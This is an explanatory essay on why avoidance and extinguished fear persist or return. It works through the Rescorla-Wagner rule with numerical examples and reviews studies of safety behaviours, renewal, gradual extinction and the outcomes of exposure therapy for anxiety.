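The dogs kept jumping even after their fear seemed to fade. If relief from fear were the reward, the jumping should have stopped. A dog that avoids every shock keeps getting the signal without one, so its fear should extinguish and the relief should shrink. Solomon, Kamin and Wynne timed both the jumps and the bodily signs of fear that the autonomic nervous system produces. About ten trials after training was complete, the dogs were jumping too early for relief from those signs to be the reward. Most went on jumping long after the signs had disappeared.

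Solomon and Wynne suggested that a fast jump might preserve the fear, because the dog leaves before it has time to become afraid, and the fear can't extinguish unless the dog feels it. That would explain why the fear lasts, but not what rewards the jump on trials when the dog isn't afraid.

In earlier experiments, Solomon and Wynne, and also Auld, used surgery or drugs to block the nerves that carry these bodily sensations to the brain, and the animals still learned to avoid. This counts against a version of the theory in which fear is a bodily state. It is weaker evidence against a version in which fear is a state of the brain, which might persist without a racing heart. Melzack accepts that reduced anxiety contributes to learning avoidance, and objects only to treating it as the whole explanation.

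*Avoidance of learnt fear* (Wong, Wirth and Pittig, 2022) traces the main alternative, an expectancy account, to Seligman and Johnston in 1973 and to later work by Lovibond. On this account, the animal expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps, and it prefers no shock. It can jump without being afraid, just as a driver can put on a seat belt without being afraid. When the shock is switched off, the animal doesn't find out, because each jump is still followed by safety, as it expected, and it never tests what happens if it stays.

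Wong and colleagues also describe a third view, in which the avoidance response produces sensations, such as the feel of the movement, that become safety signals and are rewarding in themselves. This would keep avoidance going even when the animal no longer expects much harm from the cue.

### How the response takes the credit

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, learning depends on the difference between an outcome and the summed prediction of all the cues present. The rule can reproduce the dogs' persistence if the response counts as one of the cues.

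During training, a dog that is slow to jump receives a shock, which keeps the signal's strength near +1. When it jumps in time, no shock comes, and the jump acquires negative strength until it cancels the signal, at −1. The experimenter then switches off the shock, and the dog goes on jumping:

prediction = 1 + (−1) = 0

prediction error = 0 − 0 = 0

When the dog leaves, the outcome matches its prediction, so neither strength changes, whether it has had one shock-free trial or 200. If the dog stayed, the signal would predict a shock with strength 1, but no shock would follow. At a learning rate of 0.5, the signal's strength would fall to 0.5 after one such trial and 0.125 after three.

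Occasional shocks during training leave the animal with more fear for its avoidance response to preserve. Suppose a signal is at +1 and the animal tries a new response that has no strength yet. No shock comes, and the error of −1 changes both strengths. If both learn at a rate of 0.5, the signal falls to 0.5 and the response to −0.5. They now cancel, so learning stops with half the fear gone. If the animal later fails to respond and receives a shock, the signal rises to 0.75, and the next successful response moves the two strengths to 0.625 and −0.625. Each further lapse pushes them closer to +1 and −1.

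Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, tested for this protection from extinction in people. They paired neutral stimuli with an electric shock and taught participants to press a button to avoid it. They then showed one of these stimuli repeatedly without the shock, and let only one group press the button. In the final test, neither group had the button. The group that had already gone without it showed normal extinction, while the group that had been able to press it still expected a shock and had strong skin conductance responses. These responses make it unlikely that participants were only reporting what seemed logical.

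The rule can also explain why dogs might jump into a shock. At the start of punishment, the signal is at +1 and the jump at −1, so the dog expects nothing to happen when it jumps. The shock produces an error of +1, which at a rate of 0.5 raises the signal to 1.5 and the jump to −0.5. The prediction for jumping is now 1, which matches the shock, so learning stops again. But the prediction for staying is 1.5, so the dog expects a shock if it jumps and something worse if it stays. This fits the cries that the experimenters heard.

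The dog can correct this only by failing to jump. If it happens to stay put twice in a row, the signal drops to 0.375. After one more punished jump, jumping predicts 1 and staying predicts about 0.94, so staying is better, and the gap widens each time the dog stays. Church notes that punished animals do tend to quit abruptly, running fast on one trial and refusing on the next, while unpunished animals slow down gradually.

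This explanation must be incomplete, because punishment worked quickly in some studies. Its effect may depend on how closely it resembles the original harm. Carlsmith trained some rats to run from a shock and others to run from a loud horn, then punished running with one or the other. Rats stopped running much sooner when the punishment differed from what they had learned to avoid. Church suggests that the familiar punishment recreates the conditions of training, so the rats have trouble noticing that anything has changed. Carlsmith had no unpunished group, however, so the experiment doesn't show that the familiar punishment made running more persistent than no punishment would have.

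The effect that preserves pointless avoidance also preserves useful avoidance. A driver who has worn a seat belt for twenty years without injury should not conclude that crashes are harmless. If each successful jump made the dogs a little less wary of a signal that still meant shock, they would need regular shocks to keep jumping.

### Precautions that only reduce the harm

Clinical researchers call precautions against a feared outcome safety behaviours, whether they fully prevent the outcome or only make it milder. Many everyday precautions don't fully prevent it. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (Van Uijen et al., 2018) compared the two kinds. Participants first learned to fear a cue. During extinction, some used a safety behaviour that made the threat impossible, some used one that only reduced it, and some used none. In both experiments, the behaviour that fully prevented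 the threat also prevented extinction. In the second experiment, the weaker behaviour prevented extinction in some participants but not in others.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts an intermediate outcome for a response that halves a shock. The response should acquire a strength of −0.5, because the cue and the response together then predict the half-strength shock that follows. When the shocks stop, the two still predict a half-strength shock, so its absence is somewhat surprising. The table assumes equal learning rates for the cue and the response.

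| Effect of the response in training | Strength of the response | Error on the first shock-free trial | Cue's strength when learning stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response available | none | −1 | 0 |
| Halves the shock | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cancels the shock | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, the cue loses some strength, but half of the learning from the missing shock goes to the response, which becomes a stronger safety signal than it should be. The shares depend on how noticeable the cue and the response are. If the cue's learning rate is five times the response's, the cue's strength falls to 0.58; if the rates are reversed, it falls only to 0.92. So the mixed result could mean that some people paid more attention to what they were doing and others to the cue, or that they reached different explicit conclusions, such as "the shocks have stopped" or "my precaution works better than I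 thought".

### Precautions against harmless things

Taking precautions against something that was never dangerous might lead people to believe it is a threat. In field studies, college students who followed instructions to wash and disinfect their hands repeatedly for a week reported more concern about contamination afterwards, and a week of extra checking increased people's worries about safety. Those studies could not control how dangerous the participants' surroundings were.

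*Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* (van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory version. Participants saw three coloured squares, one of which usually came with a mild shock and a loud tone, while the other two never did. They learned that pressing a button under a light cancelled the shock. In the next phase, for half of them, the light came on with one of the safe squares. At the end, everyone saw each square once without the light and rated how likely a shock was.

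In a sample of 68 students, those who had pressed the button for the safe square expected a shock from that square more than the control group did. Their expectation had not changed since before they had the button, while the control group's had fallen. The evidence that the groups changed differently is weak. The effect largely disappeared when van Dis and colleagues added back the 32 students they had excluded, such as those who never learned to use the button or did not use it for the safe square. The groups' skin conductance did not differ either.

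Averages can hide a rise in some people, so van Dis and colleagues pooled this sample with two earlier ones, for a total of 213 people. They counted a change as meaningful if it exceeded half a standard deviation.

| Expectation of shock from the safe square | Could press (99 people) | Could not press (114 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 26 | 3 |
| Did not change | 54 | 78 |
| Fell | 19 | 33 |

The difference between 26 and 3 is large, and it remained under different rules for excluding people. But the figure of about a quarter depends on the cutoff used. A statistical method that derived the boundaries from the data put only 20 of the 213 people in the rising group. The study also had only one test trial, so the effect may have been brief.

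The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that pressing the button will strengthen the link between the safe square and shock, even though no shock occurs. Suppose the square has a strength of 0.1 and the button press −1. Together they predict −0.9, where 0 means no shock. No shock occurs, so the error is 0 − (−0.9) = +0.9. At equal learning rates of 0.5, the square's strength rises to 0.55. The rule treats the press as cancelling a danger, so it reduces the error by attributing more danger to the square.

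But that would make everyone who pressed the button more fearful, and most people's expectations didn't rise. Van Dis and colleagues offer other explanations. People may infer danger from their own behaviour: in earlier studies, patients with anxiety disorders judged safe situations to be more dangerous when the person in them took precautions. Or participants may have reacted to losing the button, not to the square. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, or between the effects of pressing the button and of merely having it available.

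For overgeneralized avoidance, this may be worse than protection from extinction. If the bitten woman starts carrying a stick when she passes dachshunds, she may fail to learn that they are harmless and even come to fear them more. Laboratory evidence suggests that this happens to a minority of people, at least for a short time.

### Blocking the response

If a response prevents extinction because the learner credits it for the absence of harm, removing the response should let extinction happen. This is the idea behind response prevention. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, removing the response takes its −1 out of the sum, so the cue predicts 1 by itself. When no harm follows, the full error of −1 applies to the cue.

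In the 1960s the psychologist Morris Baum showed that rats' avoidance response extinguishes if they are prevented from making it for a while. The longer he blocked the response, the faster it extinguished. He had to block it for longer if the original shocks had been more severe. Blocking is safe only if whoever does it knows that the danger has gone, because if the shock is still on, the rat will receive it.

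In people, response prevention reduces fear more reliably than it reduces avoidance. In the study by Lovibond and colleagues, participants who didn't have the button lost their fear in the normal way. But Wong and colleagues cite four experiments in which people resumed avoidance when they could, even after extinction with the response blocked.

This can be compatible with the expectancy account. People who have learned that nothing happens if they don't press have no reason to press, but they also have no reason not to if pressing has no drawback. Blocking the response teaches them about the cue without changing what they learned about the response. In the numbers used above, the cue is at 0 and the response is still at −1. The rule also predicts that using the response again would revive some of the fear, because the sum of −1 produces an error of +1 and raises the cue to 0.5, as it did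 for the harmless square.

Avoidance may also persist because people still dislike a cue after they stop expecting harm from it. Wong and colleagues describe studies in which participants, after extinction, chose a reward paired with the safe cue over an equally attractive one paired with the old threat cue. Extinction tends to reduce dislike less than it reduces the expectation of harm. If safety signals or dislike keep avoidance going, more extinction of the cue might not help much.

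An experiment can narrow down these explanations by attaching a penalty to avoidance. Someone who presses a button after extinction may only be taking a precaution if pressing has no penalty, but someone who gives up money or food to press probably still expects harm or strongly dislikes the cue. Wong and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people with anxiety disorders are more likely than others to keep accepting a penalty for avoidance when there is no threat.

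Offering a better chance of a reward for not avoiding can also partly replace response prevention, without force. In an experiment by Wong and Pittig, people chose between two options after fear conditioning. One gave a better chance of a reward but came with a new item from the same category as the threat cue, while the other gave a worse chance and came with an item from the safe category. At first, people expected more harm from the item that resembled the threat. No shocks came, and people avoided the better option less as they came to expect less harm.

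Lemmens and colleagues gave people two chances to avoid. Participants could stay away from a feared cue, or approach it for a reward and then use a protective response, which would lose them the reward. Those who approached used the protective response on only 27 percent of trials. They were probably less fearful than the others, so the low figure does not show that a reward would persuade everyone to stop avoiding. Someone who always stays away never meets the cue, so an incentive can help them learn about it only if it is large enough to make them approach at least once.

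## Why extinguished fear returns in new places

Even when a learner does meet the cue and its fear fades, the fear may come back. Suppose the bitten woman walks past the shepherd every morning until her heart no longer races. Then she meets another shepherd in a town she is visiting, and her heart races again. This is renewal, the return of an extinguished response when the setting changes. Mark Bouton, a psychologist at the University of Vermont, has studied it in rats since the late 1970s.

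### One tone in three rooms

A recent experiment from Bouton's department shows the effect. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, Charles, Moriarty and colleagues gave 32 rats five pairings of a 20-second tone with a foot shock in a chamber, room A. Half the rats then waited one day and the other half 27 days. Over the next four days, the experimenters played the tone 60 times without a shock in room B, which had a different smell, floor and wall pattern. The rats spent equal time in room A, without tones or shocks, so that they knew both rooms well. Freezing, the usual measure of fear in rats, fell steadily.

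The experimenters then played the tone five times in each room. At the first tone, 30 of the 32 rats froze more in room A than in room B. They tested another 32 rats in room C, a familiar chamber where those rats had never received a shock, and 29 of them froze more there than in room B. The 27-day wait made no clear difference to renewal. Fear returned only briefly. By the fourth tone in room A, and the third in room C, the rats no longer froze reliably more than in room B.

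Fear can also return in the same room where it was extinguished. Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response over time. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, cite an experiment by Quirk in which rats waited in their home cages for up to 14 days after extinction, and more fear returned the longer they waited. Recovery can start overnight. In *The effects of spaced versus massed extinction training on extinction retention*, LeVasseur, Cilley and colleagues (2025) gave rats 120 shock-free presentations of a light over one, two or four days. The two-day group startled more at the start of its second day than the other groups did at the same point in training. Spacing made little difference at the final test, although each group had only five to eight rats.

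Reinstatement is the return of extinguished fear after a shock delivered without the cue. It depends on where the shock happens. According to Bouton (2006), shocks in an unrelated room do not bring the fear back, and neither do shocks in the test room if the animal then spends enough time there without being shocked.

### What the simplest rule predicts

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, enough harmless meetings bring the woman's expectation of a bite close to zero. If she had stored nothing else about the dog, she would stay calm in any town and at any later date. An unsignalled bite would not change her expectation, because the rule only updates cues that are present. So the simplest version of the rule predicts none of the three kinds of return.

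Paskewitz and colleagues point out that Rescorla and Wagner's original paper also counted the surroundings as a cue, which changes the prediction. Suppose the tone has a strength of 1, room B starts at 0, and both learn at the same rate. When the tone sounds in room B without a shock, the error starts at −1 and lowers both strengths until the tone is at 0.5 and the room is at −0.5. The two then cancel, so learning stops. In room C the tone still predicts 0.5, so half the fear returns. The learner has credited room B for the missing shock, just as the dogs in the shuttle box credited their jump. Another round of extinction in room C would lower the tone to 0.25, which is one argument for treating people in several settings.

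Paskewitz and colleagues can explain the other two kinds of return with small additions to the model. If negative strengths fade over time while positive ones last, the room's −0.5 shrinks and the fear recovers spontaneously. An unsignalled shock in the room raises the room's strength, so it no longer cancels the tone's and the fear returns.

If room B had become a general safety signal, it should also reduce fear of other things. Charles and colleagues tested this by teaching their rats to fear a clicking sound in another chamber, then playing it in rooms A and B. The rats froze equally in both rooms, which counts against the idea. Other researchers have detected such a safety effect, so the evidence is mixed.

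The other finding is harder to explain. Paskewitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned to fear two cues, and the experimenters then extinguished each fear in a different room. Rats that later met each cue in the other cue's room were more afraid than rats that met it in the room where it had been extinguished. Both rooms had been equally safe, so the rats must have learned something specific to each combination of cue and room. The rule can account for this if each combination counts as a separate cue, but it then predicts faster extinction after a change of room, and the evidence for that is also mixed.

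### A second memory tied to its setting

Bouton's explanation is that extinction leaves the link between cue and shock intact and adds a second link that suppresses it. Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, compare the control of this inhibitory link to an AND gate, an electronic switch that turns on only when both of its inputs are on. Here the inputs are the cue and the room where extinction took place. In simplified form:

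fear in the extinction room = danger link − safety link

fear anywhere else = danger link

If both links have a strength of 1, fear of the tone is 0 in room B and 1 in rooms A and C. The clicking sound has a danger link but no safety link, so it is as frightening in room B as anywhere else, which matches what Charles and colleagues found. The account also explains why fear returns when two cues swap rooms.

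Bouton treats the passage of time as another change of setting, so waiting a month after extinction is a little like moving to another room. He can therefore explain spontaneous recovery without any extra assumption. In reinstatement, by contrast, an unsignalled shock makes the room itself frightening, which revives fear of the extinguished cue.

### Why fear carries over better than safety

Rats that learn to fear a cue in one room usually fear it about as much in another, but extinction learning carries over less well. For overgeneralized avoidance, this asymmetry may matter more than renewal itself, because one bad experience can make a learner wary everywhere, and the learner may then need good experiences in each place to overcome that wariness.

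The cleanest demonstration keeps both kinds of learning in the same room. Bouton and Ricker trained 16 rats to press a lever for food in two rooms. In room A, the lights went out for a minute and a shock followed, 12 times over three days. The experimenters then turned the lights out 32 times without a shock, also in room A. They measured fear by how much the darkness interrupted the lever pressing:

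suppression ratio = presses in the dark / (presses in the dark + presses in the minute before)

A ratio of 0.5 means no fear and a ratio of 0 means the rat stopped pressing. At the end of conditioning the ratio was 0.15, so a rat that pressed 36 times in the minute before the lights went out would press only about 6 times in the dark. On the last day of extinction the ratio averaged 0.45, or about 29 presses in the dark. When the lights then went out in room B, the rats pressed less than they did in room A. If fear and safety had carried over equally well, the rats would have pressed as much in room B as in room A.

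This form of renewal is weaker than the others, and two earlier experiments in Bouton's laboratory had failed to find it. But Bouton and Ricker found it three times, once with food instead of shock.

Extinguished expectations of food also return in new places. After 22 rats learned to expect food following a tone, and then learned in the same room not to expect it, they went back to checking the food cup more often when they heard the tone in another room, although they were in no danger. This rules out the explanation that fear returns because missing a real threat is usually worse than being afraid for nothing, so animals need fresh proof of safety in each new place. Instead, what an animal learns first about a cue seems to carry over to new places more readily than what it learns later, and fear seems to have the advantage only because it is usually learned first.

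*From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* attributes the return of fear to the cue having two meanings after extinction. The animal uses the setting to determine which one applies. When a new setting leaves this unclear, the animal tends to respond to the original meaning.

Peschken (2026), in *Context Learning in Extinction*, describes recordings from single brain cells in pigeons, made to test two explanations of how extinction becomes tied to its setting. In the attentional account, an animal largely ignores its surroundings while it first learns about a cue. When the expected outcome fails to arrive, the surprise makes the animal attend to its surroundings, and they become part of what it learns. In the generalization account, the first learning carries over widely to other settings from the start, while extinction stays tied to its own setting because the animal already has a representation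 of the original one. The conference abstract does not report which account the recordings supported.

A behavioural experiment from the same university gives some support to the idea that animals learn what counts as a setting. In *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, Peschken, Hahn and colleagues let seven pigeons walk and fly around a plus-shaped arena and peck at shapes on small touchscreens for food. Each arm had its own coloured lighting and a large landmark. The pigeons learned which shape earned food in one arm, then went through extinction in a different arm, on a screen with a different background colour. In the final test, the experimenters restored either the original arm or the original screen colour, but not both.

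The screen was only seven inches across, but its colour produced the strongest renewal when the birds could see it while choosing. Peschken and colleagues note that renewal also appears in computer models that treat the surroundings as just another stimulus. If the models are right, it may be hard to predict what will count as a new place. For the woman, it might be a different street or a change in whether the dog is on a lead.

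### When a learner infers a new situation

Bouton's account describes what happens once there are two memories, but not when a learner will form a second one and when it will revise the first. The latent-cause theory of Samuel Gershman, Yael Niv and others is an attempt to explain this. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones et al., 2013) proposes that animals sort their experiences by the hidden situation, or latent cause, that seems to have produced them. Experiences that resemble earlier ones go into the same memory and revise it. If things change abruptly, the animal infers a new situation and starts a new memory, leaving the old one as it was. This inference is correct in a conditioning experiment, because the experimenter has changed the rules.

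A rough calculation shows the idea. Suppose a rat has heard three tones, each followed by a shock, and then hears five without one. It estimates the chance of a shock in any situation as (shocks + 1) / (tones + 2). If the old situation still holds, the probability of five shock-free tones is

1/5 × 2/6 × 3/7 × 4/8 × 5/9 = 1/126

In a new situation, where the rat has no record to go on, it is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6

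The five tones are 21 times more probable if the situation is new than if it is the old one. A rat that initially gave a new situation a 10 percent chance should now give it 70 percent. But if shocks follow the first and third tones, the probability of the sequence is 1/126 in the old situation and 1/60 in a new one, and the chance of a new situation rises only to 19 percent. The rat would then mostly keep revising its old memory.

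### Gradual extinction in rats

Gershman and colleagues tested this prediction by adding shocks to extinction. All the rats received three pairings of a tone with a shock and, a day later, 24 more tones. The standard group received no more shocks. In the gradual group, shocks followed tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so they became rarer. In the reverse group, they followed tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent before they stopped. The experimenters tested 47 rats for spontaneous recovery after 30 days. They gave another 32 rats two unsignalled shocks the day after extinction and tested them for reinstatement a day later. The table shows the average percentage of the tone's duration that the rats spent freezing.

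| Group | End of extinction | After 30 days | End of extinction | After unsignalled shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

In the reinstatement test, freezing rose by 41 points in the standard group but by only 6 in the gradual group, which had received five more shocks during extinction. The 30-day result is less impressive because the standard group's fear rose by only 4 points, leaving little recovery to prevent.

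The reverse group's results show that extra shocks alone do not help. They also reveal a gap in at least the simple version of the theory above. By the fifteenth tone, the gradual and reverse groups had both received five shocks, and the calculation gives the same result for both because it ignores the order of the trials. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that a full account must include how the chance of a shock changes over time.

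*Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) fixed an error in the analysis and reported that both groups with extra shocks froze more the day after extinction than at the end of it, while the standard group did not. This overnight rise in fear is hard to explain if gradual extinction had revised the original memory. The drop by day 30 may be partly due to the four further shock-free tones in the next-day test.

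Later work supports the basic effect but suggests it is fragile. In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the shocks weaker instead of rarer, halving their strength each day for three days before stopping them. Across six experiments, the 46 rats that received this treatment showed less spontaneous recovery than the 47 that received standard extinction. Rats that received the same weak shocks in a scrambled order, or were switched straight to the weakest shock, did not benefit.

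But when the fading took place in a different room from the original conditioning, or three weeks after it, the gradual groups recovered more fear than the standard groups. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the change of room or the delay led the rats to infer a new situation. The rats would then have stored the weak shocks in a new memory, leaving them with two memories that included shocks. This is a serious limitation, because people usually seek treatment in a different place from the original harm and long after it.

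The rat results can also be explained without latent causes. In a simulation by Paskewitz and colleagues, occasional shocks keep the learner's attention on the tone, so the learner attributes the missing shocks less to the room, and its association between the tone and shock weakens more.

### Why the human test was inconclusive

Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training*, tried the original schedule on 108 people. Participants saw pictures of a fish and a bird, one of which was followed by an unpleasant electric pulse. The background colour of the screen took the place of the room. During extinction, a third received no pulses, and the others received five, on either the gradual or the reverse schedule used with the rats. The original background colour then returned for the renewal test.

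The experiment could not show whether gradual extinction reduces renewal, because the gradual group's fear never fully extinguished. Averaged over the last extinction trial and the first test trial, these participants still rated a pulse about 29 points more likely after the threat picture than after the safe one, on a scale from 10 to 90. The difference in the standard group was about 9 points. The standard group was also a poor comparison, because it showed renewal in its ratings but not in its skin conductance.

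The trial-by-trial ratings suggest why. The gaps between pulses were two, three, four and five trials, so the pattern predicted a sixth pulse on trial 21. Participants' expectations rose until then and fell steeply when no pulse came, but only three trials remained. Wang and colleagues cautiously suggest that people worked out the schedule and rats perhaps did not. If so, the schedule that was meant to produce a gradual change instead taught people to expect another pulse.

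More trials might solve that problem, but earlier human studies were not very encouraging. Wang and colleagues cite three experiments by Quintero and colleagues, with 339 people in total, that ended with 32 pulse-free trials. Extinction eventually succeeded in those experiments, but gradual extinction was no better than standard extinction at preventing fear from returning or being relearned.

### Reminders before extinction

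Another way to change the original memory may be to begin extinction soon after the memory is recalled. Recalling a memory makes it changeable for a while before the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes two influential studies, one in rodents and one in humans, that presented the threat cue once as a reminder a day after conditioning, then began extinction 10 to 60 minutes later. Fear stayed low in tests of renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, and in humans the effect was still present after a year. The effect disappeared when extinction began six hours after the reminder.

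The reminder is a cue presented without a shock, so the procedure differs from ordinary extinction mainly in the pause after the first trial. Such a lasting effect from so small a change would be remarkable. By 2017, several laboratories had replicated the effect in rodents and humans, but others disputed how general it was.

### When the old fear is worth keeping

All these methods treat the original memory as a problem, but that memory can be useful if the danger returns. Animals often relearn an extinguished fear faster than they first learned it, which is called rapid reacquisition. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* lists this effect with renewal and spontaneous recovery among the ways to reveal learning that extinction has suppressed. A method that revised the memory itself should remove this advantage.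 Bouton and two colleagues found in 2004 that rats relearned more slowly when a few extinction trials still ended in food. Experiments on relapse count slower relearning as a success, even though it would be a disadvantage if the cue became dangerous again.

If the woman has forgotten the shepherd entirely when she returns to the street where it bit her, she will have to be bitten again before she starts to avoid the street. If her fear returns, she takes a detour, which is worthwhile if the risk of a bite is above the 5 percent worked out earlier. A risk that high seems plausible on that street. But her fear also returns in a town where no dog has ever bitten her, and a risk that high is much less plausible there.

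The rats in room C could not leave the chamber, and their extra fear was gone after two more harmless tones. But the woman can cross the street as soon as her heart starts to race, so a brief return of fear can become lasting avoidance.

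## Exposure therapy for anxiety

In exposure therapy, a person repeatedly faces something they fear and would otherwise avoid, in conditions where the feared outcome is unlikely, so that they can learn how unlikely it is. Exposure is the oldest part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), according to *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*. The person may face the real thing, imagine it, see it in virtual reality, or deliberately bring on a feared sensation such as dizziness. The therapist and client first rank situations by how frightening they are. For someone with social anxiety, meeting two or three friends might rank near the bottom and giving a public talk near the top.

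### One exercise, step by step

*Change of Threat Expectancy as Mechanism of Exposure-Based Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders* (Pittig, Heinig and colleagues, 2023) analysed records of 8,484 exposure exercises from a German trial. The 651 patients had panic disorder, agoraphobia (fear of places where escape or help seems hard to get), social anxiety disorder or several specific phobias. The main treatment took 12 sessions of 100 minutes. In the first four, patient and therapist identified what the patient expected to go wrong and discussed how avoidance and precautions sustain such beliefs. Patients began exposure in the fifth session, doing some exercises with the therapist and others as homework. They recorded 13 exercises each on average.

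One planned exercise was to take a crowded bus in hot weather without a phone. Suppose a patient thinks she will faint on the bus, and normally carries her phone so that she can call for help. Before leaving, she has to write down a prediction that could turn out to be false, such as "I will faint", and she puts the chance of that at 80 percent. "I will panic" does not qualify, because she may well panic, and that would not show that the bus is dangerous. If she had written "I will lose control", the therapist would have asked what that would look like. She then takes the bus without her phone. Afterwards she rates how far the prediction came true, which is 0, and the chance that she would faint if she did it again, which is now 30 percent.

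Her expectation was wrong by 80 points and has changed by 50. Pittig and colleagues apply the Rescorla-Wagner rule to these ratings, so her learning rate is the change divided by the error, 50/80 or about 0.63. The average in the trial was 0.65, but a quarter of patients were below 0.5 and another quarter were above 0.83. On average, the exercises contradicted 71 percent of what patients expected and changed 48 percent of it.

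Among the 605 patients with post-treatment data, those whose expectations were most wrong did not improve more than others. Patients who changed their expectations more did improve more, and the learning rate was the best predictor of improvement. But a patient who is certain of having a heart attack will be more wrong than one who sees a 50% chance, and may also have stronger fears, so comparing patients can't show whether a bigger surprise would help a given patient. The link between learning rate and improvement is also only a correlation, since patients who are getting better for some other reason would probably give lower ratings after each exercise too.

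### Falling fear or failed predictions

According to the older habituation account, which comes from the emotional processing theory that Edna Foa and Michael Kozak published in 1986, the patient should stay on the bus until her fear subsides. *Instructed increase in fear activation during exposure exercises does not enhance treatment* (Richter, Hamm and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as requiring that the exercise first activate the fear, and that the fear then fall both within the session and from one session to the next. The evidence that fear must fall within a session is weak. How far fear falls during an exercise predicts improvement mainly in people with narrowly defined fears, and exposure has worked even when sessions ended with fear still high. A later version of the theory gives more weight to information that contradicts the fear.

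Michelle Craske of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and her colleagues developed the inhibitory learning account, based on the finding that extinction adds a second memory and leaves the first in place. On this account, it matters more that the patient leaves the bus knowing she did not faint than that her heart has stopped racing. *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* (Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) describes a UCLA trial with separate treatments based on the two accounts.

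| | Habituation | Inhibitory learning |
|---|---|---|
| Patient rates | fear | likelihood of the feared outcome |
| Choice of exercise | next step up a list ranked by fear | one with at least a 50 percent expected chance of going wrong |
| Exercise ends | when fear has halved, or after 45 minutes | when it has tested the prediction |
| Homework | exactly the same exercise | the same prediction with other stimuli and settings |

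### Surprise, precautions and combined cues

The inhibitory learning account recommends exercises that the patient strongly expects to go badly, because a larger prediction error should produce more learning. This may not hold for everyone. Among the 41 patients who had this treatment in the UCLA trial, those with more negative moods changed their expectations less, particularly when they had been most sure of a bad outcome. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such patients may explain the result away, for example by concluding that an audience that showed no disapproval was only being polite. They suggest starting these patients on exercises with an expected risk of about 50 percent. However, the sample was small and they did not preregister this analysis.

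Therapists also ask patients to drop their precautions. If the patient rides with her phone and doesn't faint, she may credit the phone. Lovibond and colleagues found this effect, called protection from extinction, in the laboratory. Because extinguished fear can return in a new setting, the therapist varies the bus, the time of day and who rides with her. For the same reason, therapists in the German trial rarely repeated an exercise and encouraged patients to move on to other situations and beliefs.

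The Rescorla-Wagner rule sums the predictions from all the cues present, so combining feared cues ("deepened extinction") should reduce the fear of each more than presenting it alone. Suppose earlier exercises have lowered a patient's fear of buses to 0.4 and her fear of dizziness to 0.4. At a learning rate of 0.5, a harmless bus ride lowers her fear of buses to 0.2. If she also makes herself dizzy on that ride, the two cues together predict 0.8, so the error is twice as large and both fears fall to 0.

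Richter and colleagues tested something close to this with 124 patients who had panic disorder and agoraphobia. Whenever their fear began to drop during exposure, patients in one group tried to raise it again by hyperventilating, bringing on other bodily symptoms, or naming the catastrophes they feared. The other group did the exercises without these additions. Both groups improved a great deal, but at the end of treatment the first group had improved less on two of the four main measures. Four months later the groups did not differ.

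The trial is good evidence against making exposure as frightening as possible. It is weaker evidence about combining cues, because the additions raised fear without raising the expectation of harm, so they gave patients no extra surprise to learn from. In the exercises chosen for each patient, initial fear averaged 4.2 out of 10 with the additions and 2.7 without them, but both groups put the chance of a catastrophe at about 17 percent.

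### How many people recover

*The role of associative fear and avoidance learning in anxiety disorders* (Pittig, Treanor and colleagues, 2018) reports that response rates to CBT for anxiety average 50 to 60 percent, that 11 to 27 percent of people refuse to begin, and that 15 to 52 percent of those who begin drop out. If 20 of every 100 people refuse and half of the rest respond, only 40 of the 100 benefit. Refusing exposure is a form of avoidance, so the treatment may miss some of the people who avoid most.

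Other estimates are similar. The Association for Psychological Science's *Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations* reports that just under 50 percent of patients have a clinically significant reduction in anxiety. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* reports that about 30 percent of patients still have symptoms at a clinical level after exposure therapy. In the German trial, clinicians' ratings of anxiety fell from an average of 24.4 to 12.7 on a scale that runs to 56. The trial had no untreated group, so some of this large drop may have come from the passage of time.

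Long-term results vary widely. The Association for Psychological Science reports that 61 percent of children remain in remission from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) seven to nine years after treatment. Among adolescents treated for anxiety, OCD or PTSD, only 20 to 50 percent are still in remission after six years. Results may be better for narrow fears. *Long-term exposure therapy outcome in phobia* (de Vos, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that a single session for fear of spiders was still effective a year later.

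### Comparing the two treatments

The UCLA trial randomly assigned 89 adults with social anxiety or panic disorder to habituation or inhibitory learning. Simply Psychology's *New Exposure Therapy Focus Improves Anxiety Treatment* summarizes the main results. The treatments did equally well on the primary outcomes, interviewer-rated distress and patient-reported symptoms at follow-up. Self-reported anxiety fell faster during treatment in the inhibitory learning group, and just after treatment 43 percent of that group had a clinically significant change on this measure, compared with 13 percent of the habituation group.

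That gap looks large, but each group had fewer than 50 people, and it appeared on a secondary measure filled in by patients who knew which treatment they had received. The difference in time may be more useful to therapists, since the inhibitory learning group spent about 11 minutes per session on exposure, compared with 28 for the habituation group.

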